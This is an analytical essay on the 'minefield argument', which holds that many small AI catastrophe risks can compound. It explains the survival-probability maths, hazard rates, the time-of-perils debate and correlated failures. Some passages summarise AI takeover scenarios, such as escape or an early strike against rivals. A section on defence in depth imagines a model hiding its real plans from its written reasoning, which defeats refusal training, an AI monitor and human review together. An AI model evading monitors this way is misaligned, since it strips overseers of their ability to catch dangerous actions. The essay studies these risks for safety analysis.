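# The minefield argument: whether many small risks make it unlikely that we survive the transition to advanced AI

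## What the minefield argument claims and where it comes from

The minefield argument is that humanity faces many separate ways to fail during the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence, and that together these can make catastrophe likely even if each one is improbable and avoidable. Someone crossing a minefield is in the same position. A careful walker is unlikely to step on any particular mine and could avoid any one of them, but may well be killed before reaching the other side.

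The *transition* is the period from today's AI to a lasting state in which the risk of catastrophe from AI is very low. A *failure mode* is one distinct way the transition could end in catastrophe, and corresponds to a mine. The *survival probability* is the chance of getting through the whole transition without a catastrophe. *Marking* a failure mode means identifying it and making it known. Marking does not remove the danger, because people may still walk onto a mine they know about.

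### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The transition contains many failure modes.
2. Any one of them is enough for catastrophe.
3. Each has only a small chance of happening.
4. These chances are roughly independent, meaning that the chance of one failure stays about the same whether or not humanity avoids the others.
5. Nobody can leave the transition before it is over.

Suppose there are 30 failure modes, each with a 5 percent chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of survival is about 21 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how dangers that a reasonable person might dismiss individually can together make disaster more likely than not.

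Without premise 4, the argument supports a much weaker conclusion. If any one failure mode is enough to cause catastrophe, then catastrophe is at least as likely as the most likely failure mode, which here means at least 5 percent. Getting from 5 percent to 79 percent requires many failure modes that are also independent. If all 30 came from one shared weakness and always occurred together, the probability of survival would be 95 percent, even though each failure mode would still have a 5 percent probability.

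Premise 5 matters for any conclusion about pace. A walker who could turn back halfway would face only half the minefield. People can slow AI development or halt it for a time, but on this premise the danger ends only when the transition is complete, so the risks of the whole transition count. The argument also implies that dealing with a single danger improves the overall odds only a little, which is discouraging for safety work. This implication depends on premises 1 and 3, because if there are many risks of similar size, no single one accounts for much of the total.

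A failure mode is a complete route to catastrophe, so premise 2 is close to true by definition, even though it looks like the boldest of the five. The small chance in premise 3 must therefore cover the entire route. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break one kind of route into stages: a hazardous process involving AI has real effects, these spread on a large scale, intervention fails, a civilisation-wide catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails too. They insist that each stage needs its own argument. A stolen AI model or a broken safeguard is therefore only the start of a failure mode. Anyone who gives that first step a 5 percent chance and counts it as a mine has overstated the danger, possibly by a lot.

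Premise 2 describes what risk analysts call a *disjunctive* model, in which any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. In a *conjunctive* model, all the conditions must hold together, so disaster is at most as probable as the least likely one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI as its conjunctive example, since catastrophe in that model requires six conditions at once. The entry treats both types as simplifications, since a real disaster might result from A and B together or from C alone. A disjunctive model of catastrophe is also a conjunctive model of survival, because if any one of 30 failures is fatal, survival requires avoiding all 30.

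### Why avoiding each is easier than avoiding all

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories. They describe these futures as "possibilities that we can work to avoid", and point out that preventing all five is logically necessary for human survival. People may be able to avoid each of these futures, but that doesn't settle how likely they are to avoid all five.

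Philosophers have a puzzle about the difference between believing each statement in a book and believing that all of them are true. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) starts from a mathematics textbook by Raymond Wilder, whose preface thanks colleagues and takes the blame for the errors that remain. Wilder presumably believed every statement in the book, or he would have taken it out. But an author who has published before and received corrections from readers also has good reason to think that at least one statement in the new book is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each looks reasonable, and an author who claimed that the new book had no errors would seem conceited.

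Makinson tentatively proposed distinguishing the rationality of a single belief from the rationality of a whole set. Each of the author's beliefs may be rational on its own even if the set is not, and the example establishes only that the individual beliefs are rational. Makinson admitted that this has an unwelcome consequence, since an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some of them with no indication of which.

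Much of the later discussion depends on a principle called agglomeration: if it is rational to believe one thing and rational to believe another, it is rational to believe both together. *Epistemic Paradoxes*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the problem with this principle to Henry Kyburg, who in 1961 considered a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner. If a rule permits belief in anything at least 99 percent probable, it permits the belief, for each ticket, that it will lose. Agglomeration then permits the belief that no ticket will win, which contradicts the set-up, so Kyburg gave up agglomeration. Makinson returned to the subject in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* and partly restored the rule for combining conclusions, in a form the article calls "lossy".

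Someone can be 95 percent confident that humanity will avoid each of thirty failure modes, yet only 21 percent confident that it will avoid them all. These judgments don't contradict each other, because they are degrees of confidence rather than flat beliefs. It is a mistake to accept that each risk is small and conclude that the total risk must be small too.

The preface puzzle is a closer match than the lottery. Some ticket in Kyburg's lottery has to win, but no mine has to go off, just as a book may by luck contain no errors. The encyclopedia entry adds that a person can check for any one everyday mistake, such as a wrong phone number or a slow watch, but cannot check for them all, and that every check has its own small chance of going wrong. The same would hold for safeguards against AI failures, and the people who work on one danger also have less time for the rest.

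The comparison fails in two ways. An author's modesty comes from experience with earlier books, but humanity has no earlier transitions from which to learn its error rate. An author can also correct mistakes in a later printing (the 1982 reprint of Wilder's book has three pages of errata), but under Premise 2 humanity would have no chance to correct its own.

### Sotala, Soares and Karnofsky

Kaj Sotala's 2018 book chapter, "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk", was an early full treatment of the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe by many routes. Most discussion at the time focused on one scenario, in which a research group builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's), and the AGI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala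 (2018) argued that this narrow focus makes people more likely to overlook other routes. He also argued that it gives critics an easy target, because a scenario with so many specific details is improbable. Doubts about that one scenario are very weak evidence that the total risk is low.

Sotala then varied the story one part at a time. An AI might not need superintelligence if it had enough skill in one dangerous field, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It might not need to escape, because its developers could release it under competitive pressure, for criminal or ethical reasons, because they were confident it was safe, or in desperation. Or they could keep it officially confined as an adviser whose advice nobody dares to reject. An AI might also act before it was certain to win. If it had several rivals, it might move early, despite poor odds, because another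 might move first.

Sotala built complete scenarios by choosing one option under each heading. In the "classic takeover", a single AI rapidly improves its own design (an intelligence explosion) and escapes. In another scenario, people hand over functions to many AIs for profit until the AIs make all the decisions. Each scenario requires several things to happen, but any one scenario would be enough for a catastrophe. The Forum entry describes this same mixed structure. Sotala counted ten million deaths or more as a catastrophe, so some of these routes would leave most of humanity alive, though in a more turbulent world where the next AI project might fail more badly.

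In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed what has to go right for humanity to survive the transition to advanced AI. He grouped these conditions under the state of the world, the technical problem of making AI safe, and the conduct of the organisations that build it. For instance, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers under pressure must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent, not counting deliberate misuse.

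This view is more pessimistic than one in which each risk is small. Soares thinks humanity will probably fail to meet many of the requirements, and calls destruction "the default". Soares also accepts that the requirements are correlated and that some can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make worldwide coordination unnecessary. So the list fits premises 1 and 2, but not the small chances in premise 3 or the independence in premise 4.

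The minefield image comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2022 compared AI development to "racing through a minefield". A developer on the verge of very powerful AI may cause a global disaster by hurrying, but if it holds back, someone less careful may get there first and cause the disaster instead. Each racer wants to be ahead, and a single mine could endanger them all. Karnofsky's proposed solution is for cautious developers and governments to stay strong enough to contain the incautious ones.

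| Response | In the analogy | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Charting a safe path through the minefield | Technical work to keep AI systems from pursuing dangerous aims of their own |
| Threat assessment | Alerting others about the mines | Measuring how dangerous AI systems are, and demonstrating it |
| Avoiding races | Moving more cautiously | Deals between companies or countries, perhaps even mergers |
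| Selective information sharing | Keeping the incautious from catching up | Spreading safety techniques widely while guarding the files that make up a trained model |
| Global monitoring | Noticing people about to step on mines, and stopping them | State-led efforts to find and halt dangerous projects |
| Defensive deployment | Staying ahead in the race | Using safe AI to protect against other people's dangerous AI |

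In a footnote to the first of these, Karnofsky says that he used to describe alignment work as "removing mines from the minefield" and changed this to "charting a safe path" at a reader's suggestion. The difference matters because a chart protects only those who have it and follow it, whereas removing a mine protects everybody. Threat assessment is the response closest to marking mines. Karnofsky noted that it can also find evidence that the danger is low, which would let careful developers proceed with less hesitation.

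Karnofsky's minefield involves mainly one kind of danger, AI systems with harmful goals, and he was worried by the number of developers racing to build powerful AI. He thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if safety added only about 10 percent to the effort of building a powerful system, because so many developers would have the chance to skip that 10 percent. The minefield argument needs many risks, so one can accept all of Karnofsky's points and still reject premise 1.

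### The argument without the image

"Minefield argument" is not an established name, and the recent works closest to the argument use other terms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, lists an AI takeover among many "grand challenges", along with new weapons and a takeover by the humans who control the most advanced AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "pathways" and cites an earlier overview that lists only three: misalignment, a single point of failure, and overreliance on AI.

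Critch and Tsimerman come nearest to the first two premises. They classify events that kill nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, some other institution, individuals, or the AI itself. Every such event must fall into at least one category, so the list is complete, which no list of scenarios could be. This is possible because the categories are broad, and a single one such as "states" could contain one failure mode or fifty. Critch and Tsimerman assign no probabilities to the categories, and deriving a survival probability from their taxonomy requires adding premises 3 and 4.

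The premise that the risks are independent has the least support in this literature. In what they call a failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki describe the pathways as "distinct but interacting" and warn that institutions which rely on the same models or infrastructure may fail together. They decline to give a numerical probability of extinction.

The taxonomy has found readers outside AI safety. Tsimerman, a mathematician, received a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was moving from mathematical research to AI safety. The mathematician Timothy Gowers then planned a blog post about the taxonomy, though the published version is mostly about a book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he is too uncertain to argue for any particular level of concern, but he calculates that if mathematicians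 could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This bears on the discouraging side of the minefield argument, because dealing with one mine among thirty may be worth a great deal of effort even if it barely changes the odds of the crossing.

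## How small chances of failure add up

Suppose a thousand copies of the world each face 30 failure modes, and each failure mode has a 5 percent chance of destroying a world. The first destroys 50 worlds and leaves 950. If the failure modes are independent, the second is as dangerous to the remaining 950 as it would have been to the original thousand, so it destroys 5 percent of them and leaves about 902. Fewer than half the worlds are left after the fourteenth, and about 215 survive all 30.

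The same reasoning works for any list of independent failure modes. If their chances are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the survival probability S is the product of the chances of avoiding each one:

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With 30 independent chances of failure of 5 percent each, the chance of surviving them all is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent. Adding up the chances of failure would give 150 percent, which can't be a probability. The sum is too high because it counts a world once for every mine it would have hit, even though a world can be destroyed only once. In the example, the first failure mode destroys 50 worlds but the last destroys only about 11, because far fewer worlds are left by then.

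Whether catastrophe is likely depends heavily on the numbers. This table gives the survival probability for different numbers of independent failure modes.

| Failure modes | 0.1 percent each | 1 percent each | 5 percent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 30 | 97% | 74% | 21% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |

Catastrophe is more likely than not in only three of the nine cases. The chance of survival falls below one half with 14 failure modes if each has a 5 percent chance of happening, 69 if each has a 1 percent chance, and 693 if each has a 0.1 percent chance. So it matters how improbable each failure is. Many people would call both 5 percent and 0.1 percent "unlikely", but with 30 failure modes the chance of survival is 21 percent if each risk is 5 percent and 97 percent if each is 0.1 percent.

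An unknown chance is also different from a small one. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on how long civilisations last, applies the product rule to N independent threats of unknown severity. It assumes that the fraction of civilisations that survive each threat is equally likely to be anything between zero and one, which averages one half. Before any further evidence, the chance of surviving all N threats is therefore one half to the power of N, or about one in a thousand for ten threats and one in a billion for thirty. These figures are so low because the paper treats ignorance about a threat as an even chance of dying from it. The minefield argument doesn't assume this, because its third premise is that each chance is small.

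### Why the total matters more than the number

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes the product rule easier to work with. Let H be the sum of −ln(1 − p) over all the failure modes, where ln is the natural logarithm. Then

S = e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost the same as p. It is 0.01005 for a 1 percent chance and 0.0513 for a 5 percent chance. So H is roughly the sum of the individual chances, an approximation that also appears in *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of research on the limits of human lifespan.

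In the running example, the chances add up to 1.5 and the exact value of H is 1.54, so using the sum gives a survival probability of 22 percent instead of 21. In the table, a hundred failure modes at 0.1 percent and ten at 1 percent both add up to 0.1, and both give a 90 percent chance of survival. The approximation is worse when individual chances are large. A failure mode with a 50 percent chance adds 0.69 to H, not 0.5, and one that is certain to happen makes H infinite.

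Although a sceptic might suspect otherwise, the argument doesn't create danger by dividing one failure mode into ten, as long as the ten share the original 5 percent. Each then has a chance of about 0.5 percent, and the chance of avoiding all ten is 95.1 percent, compared with 95 percent before. Splitting all 30 failure modes this way produces a list of 300 and a survival probability of 22 percent, close to the figure for the original 30.

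Someone who splits one danger into several must also split its probability. A single failure mode with a 5 percent chance leaves a 95 percent chance of survival, but if it is split into ten and each is given 5 percent, the calculated chance of survival falls to about 60 percent. This mistake is easy to make with a long list, because 5 percent feels like a natural figure for anything that seems possible but unlikely.

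We therefore learn little from the number of failure modes until we know their total. We also can't infer the number from the total, because an H of 1.5 could come from thirty small dangers or from a single danger with a 78 percent chance of happening. The survival probability would be the same in both cases.

### Danger over time

A mine is dangerous only when someone steps on it, but some dangers from AI last as long as the systems are running. Statisticians describe this kind of danger with a *hazard rate*, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. More precisely, the hazard rate h(t) at time t is the chance of a catastrophe in a short interval starting at t, divided by the length of the interval, as the interval shrinks towards zero. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the risk of falls, points out that this is a rate and not a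 probability. It can be greater than one, since 0.1 a month is the same rate as 1.2 a year.

The survival probability follows from the product rule, with moments in place of mines:

1. Divide the transition into many short intervals of length Δt.
2. The chance of surviving an interval, for a world that has reached it, is about 1 − h(t)Δt.
3. Multiply these chances together to get the chance of surviving the whole transition.
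4. Take logarithms. Each interval contributes about −h(t)Δt, and as the intervals shrink, the contributions add up to minus the area under the hazard curve.

The area under the curve of the hazard rate h(t) is the *cumulative hazard*, H = ∫ h(t) dt, and the survival probability is e^(−H). This derivation doesn't assume independence, because the hazard rate at each moment is already conditional on the world having survived until then. Independence matters when someone estimates a rate for each failure mode separately and then adds the rates.

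In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies these formulas to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, which corresponds to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A 75 percent chance corresponds to H = 1.386.

The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that this period would last a year and a half at full speed, which makes the average hazard rate about 0.08 a month. Twenty-seven independent failure modes at 5 percent each would produce the same H, but Gan's model has only one kind of catastrophe, so a high estimate of total risk is not evidence that the risk is divided among many failure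 modes.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed limiting the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example to 1 percent a month. Risks from different companies add up. If five companies each created 1 percent risk a month for a year and their risks were independent, H would be 0.6 and the chance of catastrophe about 45 percent.

### If the transition lasts a very long time

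If the risk each year stays constant, the chance of surviving falls toward zero over time. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has studied nuclear risk, estimated that nuclear deterrence has roughly a 1 percent chance of failing each year, though he said that a proper analysis would take much more research. If that rate never changed, the chance of avoiding a failure would be about 50 percent after 69 years, 37 percent after a century and one in 22,000 after a thousand years.

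If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of survival falls to 80 percent in about a third of the time it takes to fall to 50 percent. At a risk of 1 percent a year, it reaches 80 percent after about 22 years. The same ratio appears in Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which considers a constant hazard rate as an explanation of why AI agents fail more often at longer tasks. On this model, the longest task an agent completes 80 percent of the time is about a third as long as the one it completes half the time. Ord adds that the model doesn't require a task to consist of equally long and equally difficult steps. Similarly, a minefield can have a roughly constant hazard rate without identical or evenly spaced mines.

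In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asked what it would take for something, such as a civilisation or the data on a hard drive, to survive forever. If the yearly chance of survival is constant and below 100 percent, the chance of surviving forever is zero. For that chance to be above zero, the yearly chance has to keep rising towards 100 percent, fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

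Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year and falls by 5 percent of its current value every year. Then

H = 0.01 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent. Eubanks has a useful way to describe this, which he calls the "years at risk". Here the answer is 20, because the whole infinite future contains only as much danger as 20 years at the starting rate.

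However, the rate of improvement has to be sustained. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) models a yearly probability of war that people gradually reduce. If they reduce it by the same proportion every year, the chance that war ever happens stays below 100 percent. But if the proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate, war eventually becomes certain. For example, if the first reduction is 5 percent and each later one is 95 percent as large as the one before, a yearly probability that starts at 1 percent levels off at about 0.36 percent. A single danger that persists in this way makes eventual catastrophe certain, even if all the others disappear.

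But survival forever is a very demanding standard and can mislead. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of existential catastrophe is below one in 870,000 a year. If some natural risk of that kind never goes away, humanity has no chance of lasting forever, but the risk hardly matters over the next thousand years.

Suppose instead that the hazard rate is 1 percent in the first year, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. The total grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the end, yet humanity has an 87 percent chance of surviving the first million years. That is better than the 82 percent in the example where it could survive forever. If the transition eventually ends, the chance of surviving it depends on how much hazard builds up before then.

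### The time of perils

Whether the transition will end is part of a wider dispute about humanity's future. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. On this view, risk is high now but will become low if humanity gets through this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that anyone who thinks the hazard rate is high today has to hope it will fall, because a rate that stayed high would eventually make catastrophe certain. The minefield argument includes the same assumption, since the transition it describes ends in lasting safety by definition.

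The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the assumption is justified. His paper *High risk, low reward* addresses people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. If the risk is a constant 20 percent per century, the expected future is worth only about four centuries like the present one, so preventing a catastrophe this century gains relatively little. If the risk is 0.1 percent per century, the expected future is worth nearly a thousand such centuries. Both beliefs can therefore be true only if the danger is temporary.

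Reducing a high risk is worth more if the dangerous period is short. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of surviving, and it makes sense to spend a lot on improving those odds, while the second is almost certain to die whatever anyone does. Similarly, if humanity faces a 20 percent risk each century, it has a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries but only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty.

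Thorstad doubts that risk will fall, mainly because the case for high risk today rests on the destructive power of new technology. Future technology will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why, and Thorstad finds the usual explanations weak.

One explanation for why risk might fall is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so uniting the world would make each of them care about at most twenty times as many people. Thorstad thinks risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Another explanation is that people will settle other planets. That would protect against asteroids, but most pessimists estimate that natural risks are only a tiny part of the total, and a colony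 on Mars might be no safer from a hostile superintelligence than Earth.

Thorstad takes an economic explanation more seriously. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They therefore spend more on safety, and risk first rises and then falls. Even in this model, an eventual catastrophe is unavoidable under some conditions. Thorstad objected that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly worry about technology. Thorstad also doubted that societies would spend the right amount on safety, because every country benefits from it and would prefer the others to pay.

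The later paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner answers the objection about technology. In their new model, more advanced technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Risk can still rise and then fall, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. But the planner chooses the best policy by its own standards, and nobody has shown that real governments would do the same, so the model doesn't give us reason to expect that risk will fall.

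Thorstad's published paper calls the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported, while an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), called it probably false. Neither conclusion settles whether AI could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the remaining risks. The published paper sets that possibility aside in a footnote.

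Matthew Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, takes up that possibility. Rendall argues that the danger from superintelligence may come only once, so treating it as a yearly risk exaggerates it. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might also remove the other risks. Rendall suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but says this is just a subjective judgement.

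Rendall also argues that uncertainty about the hazard rate makes long-term survival more likely than a single estimate suggests. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18 percent. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.4 percent, which is too low because humanity's prospects are much better if the lower rate is correct.

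If Thorstad is right, the danger may continue after the transition to advanced AI, and a 21 percent chance of surviving the transition would overstate humanity's long-term prospects. Eventual catastrophe would then be more likely, but people would have less reason to make sacrifices to get through the transition. If the time of perils view is right, the cumulative hazard has a limit, but the view doesn't determine whether that limit is low, such as 0.1, or high, such as 1.5.

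### Number, size and independence

The inputs to the formulas are very hard to estimate. With a hundred failure modes, the chance of survival is about 90 percent if each has a 0.1 percent chance of happening, but about 37 percent if each has a 1 percent chance. Nobody can reliably tell such small chances apart for events that have never happened, so two careful people could accept the same list of dangers and still disagree about whether we are likely to survive.

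The list of dangers is uncertain too. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish harm that AI systems cause by acting autonomously, harm that people cause with AI's help, and harm that comes from the way people, institutions and AI systems interact. They stress that these categories overlap. If a criminal uses an AI system that then acts in ways the criminal didn't intend, the resulting catastrophe could appear under more than one heading, and the product rule would count it twice. They also note that competition between developers often works through other dangers, such as rushed testing, instead of starting a catastrophe by itself. In the minefield analogy, competition is often more like a reason to walk faster than another mine, so it should be counted as raising the chances of the other dangers.

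The product rule also uses the same 5 percent for the thirtieth failure mode as for the first. But a world that has avoided the first twenty-nine is probably more careful than average, or was in less danger from the start, so its chance of failing at the thirtieth may be well below 5 percent.

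## When failure modes or safeguards share a cause

The 21 percent survival probability in the running example assumes that the 30 failure modes are independent. In practice, one reckless government or one flawed training method could contribute to many of them. Such a shared condition is called a *common cause*. If failure modes share a cause, disasters tend to occur together, so more possible futures have none and survival is more likely than the calculation suggests. But survival can also be less likely, because safeguards against the same failure mode tend to fail together when they share a cause, which makes that failure mode more likely.

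### What the individual chances leave open

Suppose each of the 30 failure modes has a 5 percent chance of occurring. If they always occur together, the chance of survival is 95 percent. But if 20 of them never overlap, each destroys a different 50 worlds in a thousand, and no worlds survive. The chance of survival could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent, depending on how much the failure modes overlap.

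For any list of failure modes, however they depend on one another, the survival probability S satisfies

1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ≤ S ≤ 1 − (the largest of the p's)

with zero in place of the left side if that is negative. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply bounds of the same kind, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, to the mistakes that two AI models have in common.

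The bounds are far apart only when the individual risks add up to a lot. With 30 failure modes at 1 percent each, the chance of survival is between 70 and 99 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it is between 97 and 99.9 percent, so a sceptic who thinks the risks are that small can ignore the dispute about dependence.

### A careful world and a careless one

Suppose humanity lives in one of two equally likely worlds and nobody can tell which. In the careful world, institutions handle every danger well and each failure mode has a 0.5 percent chance of happening, compared with 9.5 percent in the careless world. Each failure mode's average chance is still 5 percent. Suppose the failure modes are also independent within each world.

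The chance of survival in the careful world is 0.995 to the power of 30, or 86 percent. In the careless world it is 0.905 to the power of 30, or 5 percent. The average of the two is about 46 percent, more than double the original 21 percent.

This is because survival has more room to rise than to fall. Compared with a world where every failure mode has a 5 percent chance, the chance of survival is 65 percentage points higher in the careful world and only 16 points lower in the careless one, because it started close to zero. On a graph of survival against the chance of each failure, the curve is steep at first and then flattens out. The average of two points on such a curve is always above the curve's value at the midpoint, which is known as Jensen's inequality. Rendall's point about uncertain hazard rates has the same mathematical basis. The result holds for any number of possible worlds,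 as long as the shared factor raises or lowers all the chances together.

In this example, the correlation between any two failure modes is only 0.04, on a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. Someone who studied a single pair would probably call them independent, but over all 30 failure modes, the correlation more than doubles the chance of survival.

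In the same example, a world that has avoided 29 of the 30 failure modes is about 94 percent likely to be the careful one, so its chance of failing at the thirtieth is about 1 percent instead of 5.

Carelessness is still bad news, since anyone who learned that humanity lives in the careless world should lower their estimate of survival from 46 percent to 5 percent. The gain in estimated survival comes from not knowing which world we live in, while the average chance of each failure stays the same.

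Shared factors can also make some dangers less likely and others more likely. Strict secrecy about AI models, for example, might make it harder for terrorists to get one but easier for a small group to seize power with one. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, half of the failure modes each have a 0.5 percent chance of happening and the other half each have a 9.5 percent chance. In the other, the halves are swapped. The chance of survival is then 20.8 percent in either world, slightly lower than the 21.5 percent that independence gives. Such trade-offs can cancel the benefit of a shared cause, but they would have to be very common to bring the chance of survival close to its lower bound of zero.

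### Soares on human competence

Soares accepts that his requirements for survival are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one of the problems can probably solve others. He therefore grants that the chance of survival is greater than the product of the chances of meeting each requirement. He also says that listing more problems could not push his estimate of that chance below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

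Soares thinks that chance is small, because "the world is derpy". His main evidence is the response to COVID-19. By his account, the United States government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He also thought that only a tiny part of the AI field was working on alignment, and that most of this work avoided the problems likely to kill people. He called it wishful thinking to expect a frightening AI accident to bring everyone to their senses, since the pandemic was a warning too and the response to it was poor.

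This answers the charge that he treated connected chances as separate, but it also changes what his conclusion depends on. If someone gives the careful world a 5 percent chance instead of 50, the chance of survival falls from 46 percent to 9, which is about as pessimistic as Soares. There are still 30 failure modes, so all the extra pessimism comes from a judgement about how competent humanity is. Anyone who rejects that judgement can accept the whole list and still expect to survive.

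The evidence for the judgement is fairly thin. Most of it concerns one government's handling of one emergency, and during the same pandemic scientists developed effective vaccines within a year. Perhaps competence varies a great deal between laboratories, companies and governments. That would weaken the inference from COVID-19 to AI, but it would also make the dangers less correlated, which would lower the chance of surviving all of them towards the product of the chances of surviving each one.

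Besides competence, most of the dangers also depend on whether an early AI that turned against humanity would win. A commenter on Soares's post, titotal, objected that the post takes for granted that it would. If such an AI would usually lose, many items on the list would no longer be fatal, however foolishly people behaved. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. Uncertainty about this shared factor pushes the chance of survival above the product of the separate survival probabilities, in the same way as uncertainty about competence.

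### When layers of protection fail together

Often a failure mode is unlikely only because several protections would have to fail first. Engineers call this *defence in depth* and often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

Suppose a company has three layers of protection against dangerous actions by an AI. It trains the AI to refuse, uses a second AI to monitor the first, and has staff who investigate anything suspicious. Each layer fails in 10 percent of dangerous cases. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together in 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

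Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases a shared flaw defeats all three. Perhaps every layer relies on the model's written reasoning, and the model has learned to leave its real plans out of it. To keep each layer's overall failure rate at 10 percent, each must fail in about 5.3 percent of the remaining cases:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10

Without the shared flaw, the layers almost never fail together. But the flaw alone brings the rate of joint failure to about 5 percent, fifty times what it would be if the layers failed independently. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each fails exactly as often as it would if failures were independent.

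The more layers of safeguards there are, the more we can underestimate the risk by wrongly assuming that they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten techniques fail is one in ten billion, but if they always fail together, it is still 10 percent.

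Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique to a more reliable one that shares weaknesses with existing methods. For example, suppose the first layer of protection fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the first, reduces the overall failure rate to 2 percent. If the second layer instead fails only 10 percent of the time, but always when the first does, the overall rate stays at 10 percent.

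### Programs written separately

The classic test of whether independent work leads to independent failures comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The method should be very reliable if different programmers make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every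 program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 shared failures, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

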